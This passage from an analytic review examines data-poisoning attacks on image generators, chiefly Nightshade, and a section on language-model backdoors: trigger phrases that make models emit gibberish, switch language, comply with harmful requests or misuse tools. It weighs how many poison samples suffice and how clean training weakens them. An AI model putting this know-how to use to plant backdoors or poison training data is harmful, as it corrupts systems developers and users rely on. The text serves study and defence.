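Shan and colleagues also tried making poison with Glaze, an earlier tool from the same group that alters artworks so that models can't easily learn an artist's style. They needed about 800 samples, hardly fewer than with plain mislabelled images, so changing an image's features isn't enough to make it strong poison. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, explain that Glaze moves each artwork towards a restyled version of itself, with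 its colours and composition mostly intact. The targets therefore vary almost as much as the original artworks. Glaze's weakness as poison is what we would expect if agreement makes poison strong, although Glaze was also designed for a different purpose.

### Results with 50 to 200 samples

Across the four models, Nightshade reached an attack success rate of 70 to 80 percent with 50 samples and more than 84 percent with 200. In one series of tests on SDXL, the rate was 85 percent with 100 samples and 97 percent with 300. The claim in the paper's abstract of complete control over a prompt with fewer than 100 samples is therefore somewhat stronger than the results support.

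The poison changed the word's meaning across different prompts. With 200 poison samples in SDXL, the success rate was between 89 and 91 percent for prompts that asked for the object in a new setting, from another angle, in a different colour or in a painter's style. It stayed above 80 percent for prompts of more than 30 words.

Nightshade also worked when the attacker prepared the samples with a model other than the one under attack. With 200 samples, success rates were 87 to 96 percent when the two models matched and 72 to 90 percent when they didn't. Samples whose features agree in one model apparently still largely agree in another.

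Even the images that the classifier still accepted got worse. Some showed a dog with six legs or a misshapen car. Participants rated only 40 percent of the accepted images as usable after training with 25 poison samples, and 20 percent after 50. If the classifier rejects three-quarters of the images at 50 samples, only about 5 percent of the model's output for that word is usable.

The cross-attention maps changed in a similar way. In the poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 model, the map for "handbag" outlined a fork and the map for "hat" outlined a banana. In *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2024), from the same University of Chicago group, reported the same shift in Stable Diffusion 1.5. When 200 of the 20,000 fine-tuning pairs were poison samples targeting "bird", the map for "bird" outlined a chandelier. That map still outlined a bird in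 another model, where the 200 samples targeted "fish" instead.

### The gap between share and effect

In the model trained from scratch, 50 poison samples make up about 2 percent of an average concept's data, and an exact denoiser would return poison at that rate. A clean model might also make ordinary mistakes 8 percent of the time, so we would expect a total failure rate of about 10 percent instead of 70 to 80 percent.

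To measure this gap, suppose that each poison sample counts for w clean ones. With p poison samples and n clean ones, poison should then determine a fraction

f = wp / (wp + n)

of the output. The table gives the value of w that matches the measured failure rates after subtracting ordinary mistakes. For 50 optimized samples, it uses the middle of the reported range. For continued training, it counts only the 160 or so clean samples that 100,000 random pairs would contain for an average concept.

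| Training | Poison samples | Share of the concept's data | Failure rate | Clean samples each one counts for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 500 mislabelled | 18% | 77% | 14 |
| From scratch | 50 optimized | 2% | 75% | 120 |
| Continued | 750 mislabelled | 82% | 85% | 1.1 |
| Continued | 50 optimized | 23% | 75% | 9 |

In both kinds of training, an optimized sample counts for eight or nine times as much as a mislabelled one. Agreement among the optimized samples is supposed to explain this part of the gap. This ratio doesn't depend on how many of the clean images are useful, since both kinds of poison compete with the same clean images.

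Mislabelled photographs don't need any special advantage in continued training if the old data no longer counts. In the model trained from scratch, however, each one counts for 14 clean samples, and that excess must have another cause. The excess would be smaller if only useful pictures were counted. If "dog" has about 830 of them, as estimated earlier, a mislabelled image counts for 5 clean ones and an optimized image for 44.

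### Agreement changes the speed of learning

With a squared-error loss, agreement among the poison samples shouldn't affect the final result of training. If a model learns a single number from 98 clean values that average 0 and two poison values of 10, the best answer is 0.2, whether the clean values are all exactly 0 or range from −50 to 50. Cancellation among the clean values can only affect how quickly the model approaches that answer, so it helps the attacker only if training stops early or the network can't fit all the data.

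When training continues on a model that already draws dogs well, the updates from clean dog pictures add up to almost nothing, while those from the poisoned pictures all move the output towards cats. Once the output shifts, the clean updates begin to move it back towards dogs, but a short training run may well end before the two effects balance.

Shan and colleagues also tested how long the poison lasts. They poisoned a Stable Diffusion 2 model with 500 samples, then trained it further on clean data only. After 200,000 more pairs, the attack success rate was still 84 percent. Those pairs would include about 330 pictures of an average concept, and an exact denoiser for the new data would contain no poison. A few hundred clean pictures therefore did not undo the effect of a few hundred poison samples, as we would expect if the model learns more slowly from clean pictures.

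A different kind of clean training works better. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, poisoned Stable Diffusion 3.5 so that it drew Donald Trump for prompts about a joker. They then trained it with a reward model, a separate network that scores generated images according to human preferences, and the effect of the poison gradually faded. This training scores the images the model generates, so it acts directly on the wrong ones. But if the reward model has learned from poisoned preferences, the same feedback loop can amplify a small bias.

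SDXL did not go through preference training, but every model with a public technical report since August 2025 did, according to a survey by Duan, Yao and colleagues. Nightshade's success rates may therefore overstate how much poison would remain in a finished newer model.

### Measuring amplification directly

In the experiment with visual marks in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, the poison images all contained the same mark but showed many kinds of objects. The researchers chose a target class, such as garbage trucks, added the mark to images from other classes, and gave those images the target class's caption. After fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, they generated 1,000 images with the target caption.

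The table compares results for two datasets, ImageNette with ten classes and Caltech15 with fifteen. The poisoning rate is the fraction of images from the other classes that received the mark. The second column gives the resulting share of poison among images with the target caption, assuming the ImageNette classes are equal in size.

| Dataset and poisoning rate | Poison among target captions | Outputs with the mark | Outputs with the mark and a wrong object |
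|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, 5% | 31% | 50.2% | 33.8% |
| ImageNette, 10% | 47% | 73.4% | 54.0% |
| Caltech15, 5% | 41% | 90.4% | 52.8% |
| Caltech15, 10% | 58% | 94.0% | 69.6% |

The percentage of generated images with wrong objects exceeded the percentage of poison images in the training data by 3 to 12 points, while the percentage with the mark exceeded it by 19 to 49 points. The model therefore amplified the feature that the poison images shared much more than the features that differed among them. This is the clearest experimental support for the agreement argument, although a small mark that looks the same every time may also be easier to learn than any object.

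By the earlier calculation, a mislabelled image in this experiment counted for only 1.1 to 1.6 clean ones in producing wrong objects, close to the 1.1 for mislabelled images in Nightshade's continued training. So fine-tuning on ordinary mislabelled images seems to produce wrong objects only slightly more often than the share of mislabelled images would predict. Neither result explains the much larger excess in the model trained from scratch.

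Another test used images that occurred several times in the training data as poison. The rate of wrong objects rose by only 0.5 to 4 percentage points. Copies of one image agree perfectly, so the attack should have been much stronger if agreement between individual images were all that mattered. However, the different images in the set still showed many kinds of objects, so their combined effect was much less consistent than that of Nightshade's samples.

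The experiment also included a clean-label attack designed for classifiers. Each altered image kept its correct caption but had a small change that makes a classifier more likely to mislabel it. The diffusion model learned to reproduce the mark but never drew the wrong object. Small changes to an image evidently have to target the features the diffusion model itself uses in order to work.

### Guidance, sampling and the measure of success

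Classifier-free guidance can increase an advantage the poison already has, but in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* it mattered less than the poisoning rate. On CIFAR-10, a sampler that adds more randomness produced 17.1 percent fewer marked images with the wrong object.

These effects come from how the model generates images after training, so the training updates can't explain the whole gap. But Shan and colleagues used the same tests for mislabelled and optimized samples, so guidance alone can't explain the difference between the two kinds of poison unless it amplifies uniform images more than varied ones.

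Longer training didn't strengthen the poison in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, where most of the Stable Diffusion models trained for 50 passes through the data. If the excess came only from stopping early, it should have shrunk with more training, but the researchers don't say whether it did.

The attack success rate may also exaggerate how completely the poison overrides the clean data, because the classifier may count a badly distorted dog as another object. Shan and colleagues show many examples in which the replacement appears, but they don't report how often it does. If the network blends dogs and cats, a blended image can count as a successful attack even though the clean data contributed to it. The weights of 14 and 120 would then be too high.

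In the ImageNette test in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, with a poisoning rate of 10 percent, only 0.5 percent of the outputs showed a wrong object without the mark. Nearly all the failures resembled the poisoned images, so general damage can't explain the wrong objects.

### Similar images dominate even without poison

In *Dominant vs. Dominated*, Jeong and Lee (2025) tested whether concepts with uniform training images crowd out other concepts. They had noticed that the prompt "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster" reliably produced the castle but rarely a coaster. Photographs of the castle look much alike, while coasters come in many shapes, colours and materials.

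To test this, they taught Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 three new names, for a castle, a mountain and an arena, using photographs of Neuschwanstein, Machu Picchu and the Colosseum. For each name they assembled five sets of 120 images that differed only in how similar the images within a set were, from nearly identical to more varied. They then combined each new name with another concept in 100 prompts and generated ten images per prompt.

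An automatic image-reading model answered five yes-or-no questions about each of the two concepts. With C₁ positive answers for the new name and C₂ for the other concept, the dominance score is

C₁ × (5 − C₂) / 25 × 100

A picture with five positive answers for the castle and one for the coaster scores 80. In both models, the scores tended to rise as the training images became more alike. More similar training images therefore gave a concept more influence over the picture without any added data.

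Jeong and Lee also looked at 300 prompts in which one concept usually crowded out the other. At the first denoising step, the dominant word received the most attention in the low-resolution layers for 84 percent of these prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 54 percent in Stable Diffusion 2.1. Attention to the other word then faded within a few steps. Uniform training images can thus affect denoising early enough to change a picture's subject, which a single isolated image probably can't.

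In these prompts, two different words compete, whereas poison competes with clean images for the same word. The models also trained on each set for 100 passes, so they may have come close to memorizing a uniform set. The experiment supports the general idea that agreement increases influence, but we can't use it to estimate how much stronger agreement makes a poison sample.

### Separating the ingredients

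Nightshade's samples differ from ordinary mislabelled ones in their captions, images and disguise, and Shan and colleagues didn't test these differences separately. Ding and colleagues later made a partial comparison by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 image-caption pairs, including 40 poison samples for each of 100 concepts. One version used undisguised, model-generated pictures as the poison, and the other used photographs altered with Nightshade's published code.

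Before poisoning, 90 percent of the generated images matched their prompts. For the poisoned concepts, the undisguised pictures reduced this to 64 percent and the altered photographs to 81 percent. The undisguised pictures were also stronger when the researchers poisoned 250 or 500 concepts. The disguise therefore seems to weaken the attack, which suggests that Nightshade's advantage over ordinary mislabelled photographs comes from its captions and generated anchors.

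That conclusion is tentative because so many simultaneous attacks also harmed untargeted concepts. With the altered photographs, accuracy on these fell to 72 percent, below the 81 percent for the poisoned ones. Much of the damage must therefore have come from the attacks' combined effect.

The effect of 40 altered photographs per concept is also surprisingly small next to the 70 to 80 percent failure rate that Shan and colleagues measured with 50 samples. Ding and colleagues chose their targets from the most frequent nouns, which should be harder to poison. They also used a different test, which accepted any image whose CLIP similarity to the prompt exceeded a threshold. These differences may explain the gap, but no independent group seems to have published a replication of the original single-concept result. The most useful replication would keep 50 samples and change the captions, the anchors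 and the disguise one at a time.

Ding and colleagues also explain in theory why samples that agree are easy to learn. They describe training as matching a map of captions to a map of images, and score the difficulty of the match by how far each image lies from its caption and how much the two maps differ in structure. If 1 percent of the data poisons a single concept, the score, which is 0.44 for clean data, rises by at most about 0.008. They conclude that the model can learn the false link about as easily as a true one. When many concepts have conflicting replacements, the score rises and the model may learn a meaningless average instead. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) builds on the same idea to plant many false links without that collapse.

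The theory explains why a model can learn a false link, but not why that link should override the true one. A model that learned the poisoned dataset perfectly would still draw mostly dogs when prompted for a dog.

### Whether the samples are outliers

The latent features of a Nightshade sample are unusual for an image captioned "dog" but quite typical of the dataset as a whole. They are probably more typical than those of an average photograph of a cat, because the anchor is a plain picture of the kind the model generates by default.

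Martin and colleagues examined how a network built to detect Glaze and Nightshade alterations represents the altered images internally. The images were still grouped by what they visibly showed, with smaller subgroups for each kind of alteration, so a poisoned image of a dog stayed with other dog images. This is consistent with the attack's success, because a detector and a diffusion model use different features. Whether a poisoned image is an outlier therefore depends on which model's features are used.

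The crafted examples' training updates don't stand out clearly either. When Shan and colleagues searched for poison by looking for unusual updates, they found less than a third of it, even while wrongly flagging 10 percent of the clean data. Natural images vary so much that many look at least as unusual as the poison.

Nightshade's poison samples have two advantages over a single odd photograph of a dog. Each sample has the others as close neighbours, as Merger and Goldt's handwritten digits do. The samples are also made of common features, which networks seem to learn early and tend to overproduce.

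## Whether the share or the number of poisoned samples matters

An attacker who needs 100 poison samples today may need the same number, or far more, once developers train on larger datasets. The number may depend on whether the poison competes with every clean picture of the concept that the model has ever trained on, or only with those in the latest update. It's also possible that clean data hardly matters and that a certain number of samples is enough for a dataset of any size.

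### Training from scratch

Shan and colleagues measured the effect of clean data in the model they trained from scratch. They added clean pictures of the target concept and its neighbours from LAION-5B, then found how many Nightshade samples it took to raise the attack success rate above 90 percent. That number increased linearly with the amount of related clean data and was 2 percent of it on average.

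A linear increase doesn't mean that the attacker always needs 2 percent. The general form of a straight line is

p = a + b · n

where p is the number of poison samples needed, n is the number of related clean pictures, and b is the number of extra poison samples for each clean picture. The constant a is the number that the attack would need with no related clean data at all. An average concept had 2,260 clean pictures, and 2 percent of that is 45. But 50 samples gave a success rate of only 70 to 80 percent, while 200 gave 96 percent, so concepts with this little clean data apparently needed more than 2 percent. We would expect this if a is well above zero, though Shan and colleagues don't report a value for it.

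In the full LAION-Aesthetic dataset, about 600,000 captions would contain "dog", and 2 percent of that is 12,000 poisoned samples. For "alien" and its neighbours, the same calculation gives about 1,400. These are rough guesses, because the dataset is 600 times as large as the one in the experiment and nobody has tested the attack on a model trained from scratch at that scale.

### Continued training

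The three pretrained models were originally trained on 986,000 clean images per concept, and 2 percent of that would be almost 20,000 poison samples. Yet in SDXL, 100 Nightshade samples gave a success rate of 85 percent, and 200 gave 96 percent. The clean images from the original training therefore can't have counted as much as the clean images did in the model trained from scratch.

The update itself would have included only 50 to 100 clean captions with "dog" among its 50,000 to 100,000 random pairs. With 100 poison samples, between half and two-thirds of the update's "dog" captions would have been poison. Even with 50, the share would have been between a third and a half.

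But if only the update counted and the 2 percent ratio still applied, two or three samples should have been enough. The table compares these predictions for an average concept with the number of samples Shan and colleagues needed for a 90 percent success rate.

| Assumption | Trained from scratch | Continued training |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of all related clean pictures | 45 | 20,000 |
| 2% of those in the latest update | 45 | 2 to 3 |
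| Measured | 50 to 200 | 100 to 200 (SDXL) |

Neither assumption works for continued training. Success rates were also similar in the two settings, although the amount of clean data per concept differed by a factor of more than 400. With 200 poisoned samples, they were 96 percent in the model trained from scratch and 87 to 91 percent in the pretrained ones. One explanation is that both kinds of training require a similar minimum number of poisoned samples and that the pictures from earlier training add little to that minimum. But the models, datasets and training schedules all differed, so the similarity may be partly a coincidence.

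A fixed number of poisoned samples can't fully explain the results for the pretrained models either, since mislabelled images corrupted concepts with a high semantic frequency less often. That result doesn't show whether the clean pictures in the original data or those in the update protect a concept, because a concept that is common in the original data is also common in a random update from the web.

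Shan and colleagues didn't report a test with updates of different sizes. If a developer continued training on 10 million random pairs, about 10,000 captions would include "dog", and 100 poison samples would be about 1 percent of the dog samples. If the clean pictures in the update protect the concept, the attacker would need many more poison samples than in these experiments.

### How long the poison lasts

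Shan and colleagues poisoned a Stable Diffusion 2 model with 500 samples, and further training on 200,000 clean pairs lowered the attack success rate only to 84 percent. This suggests that earlier updates still count, because if only the latest one did, the next clean update should have removed the poison.

The result makes more sense if we count all the data from the poisoned update and the training after it. For an average concept, this data would include about 490 clean pictures, so the 500 poison samples would still be about half of the total. Pictures from the original training might count for less because they now affect the outcome only through the weights, which each new update changes.

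The success rate was well above one half, and in the model trained from scratch, Nightshade samples had more effect than expected from their share of the data. Shan and colleagues don't report how much clean data would remove the effect entirely.

### 250 documents in language models

The best evidence for a fixed number comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. A successfully poisoned model writes normally until the trigger appears in the prompt, then produces gibberish. The researchers measured the resulting increase in perplexity, which indicates how improbable a text is, and counted an increase of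 more than 50 as a success.

The attack succeeded at all four model sizes with 250 poisoned documents, where the increases exceeded 200, but failed with 100. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or word fragments), more than 20 times as many as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's.

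Larger models may learn more from each example, which could hide any protection from the extra clean data. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of data, and 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect each time. In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the attack to succeed more than 80 percent of the time, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. A formula they fitted to these results implies that a hundredfold increase in data raises the number needed by only about five examples, although they note that other formulas could fit as well.

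The amount of clean training before the poison also made little difference. Souly and colleagues took versions of the language model Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of training, and trained each on fully poisoned batches. All three learned to switch from English to German after about four batches. Earlier training on many clean pictures likewise gave the pretrained image models little protection.

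The number of poisoned examples needed does depend on how the model trains. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo by a factor of 16, the number needed for an 80 percent success rate rose from 20 to 90. The Pythia model also needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained more of them. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate updates that include poisoned examples, so putting many in one batch makes each less effective.

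Later clean training weakened these attacks, but at very different speeds. In Pythia, the success rate fell slowly. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which the researchers had trained to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, it fell to almost zero after 100,000 clean examples. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples of German questions with English answers brought it below 30 percent. Clean examples that directly oppose the unwanted behaviour can evidently weaken an attack more than a much larger number of random ones. In Nightshade's persistence test, only about one clean pair in 600 related to an average target concept.

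### Why a trigger phrase is a special case

The 250-document result is compatible with the linear increase in *Nightshade* because the two experiments added different kinds of clean data. Shan and colleagues added clean pictures of the concept under attack, whereas Souly and colleagues added text that didn't contain the trigger. A trigger phrase is like a concept with no clean data, so n stays at zero however much other text the model trains on, and the formula reduces to p = a. The attacker needs only enough poisoned examples for the model to learn a new association.

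For an ordinary word, the attacker has to teach the new association and outweigh the clean pictures that contradict it. Both the number and the share of poisoned samples can therefore matter, if we calculate the share only from related data. Unrelated data should have little effect in either case.

The Llama experiment included some related clean data, namely harmful requests without the trigger, followed by refusals. But Souly and colleagues always used equal numbers of these and poisoned examples. When they increased the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, they added only harmless requests. The number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed, so adding harmless requests did little to weaken the attack. They didn't test what would happen if the refusals outnumbered the poisoned examples by a hundred to one.

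*SilentCall* (2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and benign examples separately when planting a backdoor in how Qwen3-4B, a small language model, calls software tools. Its 161 runs used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 benign ones. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90 percent success rate, even when almost half the data was poisoned. Success became common with about 1,000 or more. Near that boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed, so a single run could easily give a misleading threshold.

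A large share of poisoned samples was therefore not enough when there were too few of them. But the amount of benign data varied only fourfold, and that data mainly kept the model from misbehaving without the trigger. An attack on an ordinary word would also have to overcome clean examples of that word.

### Phrases and triggers in image models

*Silent Branding Attack* (2025) provides the closest comparison for an image model. Jang, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL on 3,000 images, some with an added logo, and measured how often the logo appeared in new pictures. In one version, the captions didn't distinguish the images with the logo from the rest. In another, only the images with the logo had the phrase "4K, high quality" in their captions. The table gives the percentage of generated images that contained the logo, with the poisoning rates converted into numbers of images.

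| Images with the logo | No special phrase | With "4K, high quality" |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (1%) | not tested | 6.5% |
| 150 (5%) | not tested | 45.5% |
| 300 (10%) | not tested | 51.5% |
| 750 (25%) | 10.5% | 65.0% |
| 1,500 (50%) | 25.6% | not tested |
| 3,000 (100%) | 45.0% | not tested |

150 images with the phrase had about as much effect as 3,000 without it. Jang and colleagues relate this to concept sparsity, since clean images in the fine-tuning data don't interfere with a phrase that their captions never contain. SDXL had presumably seen many captions with "4K" during its original training, but the attack still worked, which again suggests that old data offers little protection.

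The phrase also lets us separate the number of poisoned samples from their share of the phrase's captions. Every caption with the phrase belonged to a poisoned image, so that share was 100 percent in each row. Yet the logo appeared ten times as often with 750 poisoned images as with 30. The total amount of data stayed the same, so the poison's share of the whole dataset rose with the number. Adding a logo is also a different task from replacing an object, because the picture can still show everything else in the prompt.

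*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) poisoned CLIP's training data and enlarged the dataset while keeping the percentage of poison constant. The success rate rose quickly once there were enough poisoned samples and then levelled off, whereas it should have stayed the same if only the share mattered. Attacks on a single image levelled off at 35 samples. To pass 80 percent on the main measures, backdoors triggered by a word needed 75 samples and those triggered by a sentence needed 250.

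The minimum amount of poisoned data varies even within one kind of attack. *TooBad* (Truong and Le, 2026) hides a trigger in the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. On CIFAR-10, it reached a success rate of over 85 percent with 0.5 percent of the data poisoned, or 250 of the 50,000 images. Earlier attacks of this kind typically needed 10 percent, or 5,000 images, and the difference came largely from a better choice of trigger. In *Customization under Fire* (2026), the success rate of an attack through a small add-on for an image model rose from under 30 percent with 5 training samples to nearly 100 percent with 15. In both cases the attacker also carries out the training, so the numbers don't apply to an attacker who can only post images online.

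### Nightshade on newer models

Duan, Yao and colleagues ran Nightshade on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has a newer architecture than the models in the original experiments. They tried to make the model add something to its pictures, such as blood in a traffic accident, or draw strawberries whenever a prompt mentioned fruit. They used a majority vote of three image-reading models to decide whether the target appeared. Across six such goals, it appeared in 52 to 94 percent of the pictures, compared with 0 to 9 percent for the clean model. On SDXL, the range with Nightshade was 44 to 91 percent.

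In a training run on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with 2 percent poisoned samples, the first 128 of them were enough to make the target appear more often than in the clean model for every goal, so the vulnerability isn't limited to older architectures. But the researchers don't report how many clean captions contained words such as "fruit", so we can't tell whether the number of poisoned samples or their share of the related data determined the result. Adding strawberries to pictures of fruit is probably also easier than replacing dogs with cats, because a strawberry already fits the prompt.

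Jang and colleagues had less success with Nightshade. They report that the model reproduced one fixed picture when all the poison samples had the same target image. When the target images varied, either the clean data outweighed the poison samples or output quality dropped sharply. This conflicts with the results of Shan and colleagues, who generated a separate anchor image for each sample. Jang and colleagues show example pictures but no success rates, so it is hard to tell how much their test differed from the original. If varied targets do weaken the attack, the number of samples needed will depend heavily on how similar the target images are.

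### Varying each number separately

An experiment could separate these explanations by independently varying the clean data in the original training, the clean data in the update and the poisoned data. Researchers would train one text-to-image model from scratch, then update many copies of it separately, poisoning a single concept in each. They would randomly assign each concept 1,000 or 10,000 clean pictures in the original training, counting pictures of closely related concepts, and use invented words as concepts with no clean pictures.

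Each update would contain 0, 100 or 1,000 clean pictures of the target and 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 or 800 poison samples, with unrelated pairs added to bring every update to the same size. Testing three targets for each combination would take 162 updates, about as many runs as in *SilentCall*. The learning rate and the number of passes through the data would have to stay the same throughout, because the learning rate strongly affected the results of Souly and colleagues.

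For each amount of clean data, the researchers would find the smallest number of poison samples that gives a 90 percent success rate and fit

p = a + b_old · n_old + b_new · n_new

where n_old and n_new are the numbers of related clean pictures in the original training and in the update. If all clean pictures count equally, b_old and b_new should be the same. If only the update matters, b_old should be zero. If a fixed number is enough, both should be zero. A second set of updates with 10,000 and one million pairs, but the same pictures of the target, would test whether unrelated data dilutes the poison.

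The evidence so far suggests that b_old is small, b_new is positive, and a is between a few dozen and a few hundred for Nightshade samples. The most informative test would be to poison a concept that has 10,000 pictures in the original dataset and none in the update. If corrupting that concept took no more poisoned samples than corrupting an invented word, a large original dataset would offer no protection once training continues on new data.

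## Whether the damage stays within one concept

Related concepts such as "dog" and "puppy" share model weights and have similar text vectors. Clean pictures of related concepts therefore make "dog" harder to poison, but poison aimed at "dog" can also change what the model draws for "puppy".

For a small training step, these links are equally strong in both directions. Suppose the output is a single number, and g(a) and g(b) are the arrows that show how strongly the outputs for captions a and b respond to each weight. One step on caption a changes the output for b by about

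learning rate × [g(a) · g(b)] × error on a

Swapping a and b doesn't change the product in brackets. A rare word that benefits from clean images of its neighbours should therefore also be harmed when someone poisons those neighbours.

### How far poison spreads in SDXL

Shan and colleagues poisoned one concept at a time in SDXL, then prompted the model for about 2,000 concepts. They sorted these concepts by distance from the poisoned one in the text encoder's feature space. The table shows the average attack success rate at each distance.

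| Distance from the target | Number of concepts | 100 poison samples | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the target) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The poison had no measurable effect on the concepts most distant from the target, where poisoned models failed no more often than clean ones, which fail up to 8 percent of the time. It does damage concepts close to the target, so users can't avoid the problem by rewording "dog" as "big puppy".

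Tripling the poison raised the target's rate by 12 percentage points, but it raised the rate for concepts at distances of 6 to 9 by 33 points. After the first 100 samples, adding more poison mainly spreads the damage to other concepts. The damage also extends well past a distance of 4.8, the cutoff for counting neighbours in semantic frequency, so that count probably omits some clean data that helps protect a concept.

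Closeness in the text features can't be the only reason damage spreads from one concept to another. "Dragon" and "fantasy art" are far apart in those features, but poisoning "fantasy art" also affected "dragon" and the prompt "a painting by Michael Whelan", a well-known fantasy artist. The poisoning hardly changed images in Van Gogh's style.

In a larger test, Shan and colleagues poisoned 28 art styles, then prompted the models with the names of 195 artists who worked in those styles, without naming the style. For example, they gave a model with poisoned "cubism" the prompt "a painting by Picasso". Across the four models, the attack's success rate on these prompts was 77 to 81 percent with 100 poison samples and 91 to 96 percent with 200, about as high as for the styles themselves. The models presumably learned "Picasso" and "cubism" from many of the same paintings.

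The choice of captions also affects the spread. When some poison captions were close to the target in meaning but didn't contain the target word, the success rate with 200 samples rose from 79 to 90 percent for concepts at distances of 3 to 6. It fell slightly for the target, from 96 to 94 percent, and stayed at 5 percent for the most distant concepts.

### Side effects from 20 images

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023) independently found a similar spread in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on 5 to 50 variants of a hateful meme, all captioned "a photo of a cat". After fine-tuning on 20 images, the model also drew pictures resembling the meme when prompted for a dog, and in some cases even for a truck or an airplane.

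The researchers measured how similar two concepts were by generating 100 pictures of each with the clean model and comparing the pictures' features. The poison had a stronger effect on concepts whose pictures more closely resembled the target's. The researchers tested only three other concepts for each target, so the results show the direction of this relationship but not how far the effect reaches.

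For one meme, 20 poison images raised the Fréchet inception distance (FID) on everyday prompts from 40 to 92. FID compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs, and a lower score is better. The damage was probably this broad because the fine-tuning data contained only poison images.

Adding one ordinary photograph of a dog reduced the FID to 49. The model again drew recognisable dogs, trucks and airplanes. On a scale of 0 to 100, similarity to the meme fell by 10.9 points for "dog" and by 5.4 points for "cat", the target. The clean dog photograph therefore gave "cat" some protection too, which is direct evidence that training on either concept affects the other.

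### Poisoning hundreds of concepts

Two attacks on unrelated concepts can coexist. Shan and colleagues poisoned "dog" with cats and "fantasy art" with impressionism, using 100 samples for each. When a prompt contained both terms, the model drew a cat in a roughly impressionist style.

Poisoning hundreds of randomly chosen nouns, with 100 samples each, made the whole model worse. The evaluation used images generated from 20,000 everyday prompts. The alignment score uses CLIP to measure how well an image matches its prompt.

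| Poisoned concepts | SDXL: alignment | SDXL: FID | From scratch: alignment | From scratch: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 15.0 | 0.31 | 17.2 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 28.5 | 0.29 | 22.5 |
| 250 | 0.24 | 39.6 | 0.27 | 29.3 |
| 500 | 0.21 | 47.4 | 0.24 | 36.1 |
| 1,000 | not reported | not reported | 0.22 | 44.2 |

SDXL with 500 poisoned concepts was nearly useless, given that a program that outputs random noise scores 0.20 and 49.4. The model trained from scratch needed about twice as many poisoned concepts for similar damage.

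The number of poisoned concepts seems to affect these scores, because the poison's share of the data can't fully explain them. With 100 poisoned concepts, poison made up 9 to 17 percent of the SDXL update, depending on which of the two reported update sizes is correct. With 1,000, it made up 9 percent of the data for the model trained from scratch, yet that model did much worse. The two models also differ in other ways, which may explain part of the gap.

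The ordinary spread of damage between neighbouring concepts could explain part of the collapse. In the single-concept test, an average of 18 of the 2,000 other concepts were within a distance of 6 from the target. If that also holds for randomly chosen nouns, poisoning 250 of them would give about nine in ten words at least one poisoned neighbour, and the average word would have two. Each poisoned neighbour has its own replacement, so the model would learn to draw several different wrong things for the same word.

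Ding and colleagues showed that pictures for "seashell" and "balloon" became incoherent even though both words were more than 4.8 away from every poisoned concept. Weak effects from many poisoned concepts might add up, since poison still has a weaker effect at distances of 6 to 9, and with 500 poisoned concepts, an average word would have about 13 in that range.

### Conflicting links in cross-attention

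Ding and colleagues attribute the collapse, which they call "implosion", to conflicting links in cross-attention. Their score for how hard a dataset's links are to learn, the alignment difficulty, is

AD = (α / N) Σᵢ D(xᵢ, cᵢ) + ((1 − α) / N²) Σᵢₖ |D(xᵢ, xₖ) − D(cᵢ, cₖ)|

Here xᵢ is an image, cᵢ is its caption, N is the number of pairs, and D is a distance between CLIP features, scaled between 0 and 1. The first term covers mismatched pairs, the second covers differences in structure, and the weight α is 0.8.

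For clearly separate concepts, the difficulty can provably rise with the number of poisoned concepts. The claim that high difficulty leads to meaningless averages is a conjecture, and the theory doesn't predict how high the difficulty must be for this to happen.

To test this, they extended their comparison of undisguised pictures and altered photographs from 100 to 500 concepts, still with 40 poison samples for each. The table shows how often images of untargeted concepts matched their prompts.

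| Poisoned concepts | Poison in the update | With undisguised pictures | With altered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 8% | 66% | 72% |
| 250 | 20% | 44% | 63% |
| 500 | 40% | 34% | 55% |

The cross-attention maps changed as expected from the theory. After a single attack, the maps outline the replacement. In a collapsed model, they look like scattered noise, and when a prompt names two objects, the maps for the two words are almost the same.

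The difficulty scores are weaker evidence for conflict. With undisguised pictures, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.59 as the number of poisoned concepts went from 0 to 500. The whole increase came from the first term, which rises with any mismatched pairs, whether or not they conflict, while the second term fell slightly. Disguised photographs for 500 concepts also scored lower than undisguised pictures for 100 but did more damage, probably because the disguise changes CLIP's features much less than the diffusion model's.

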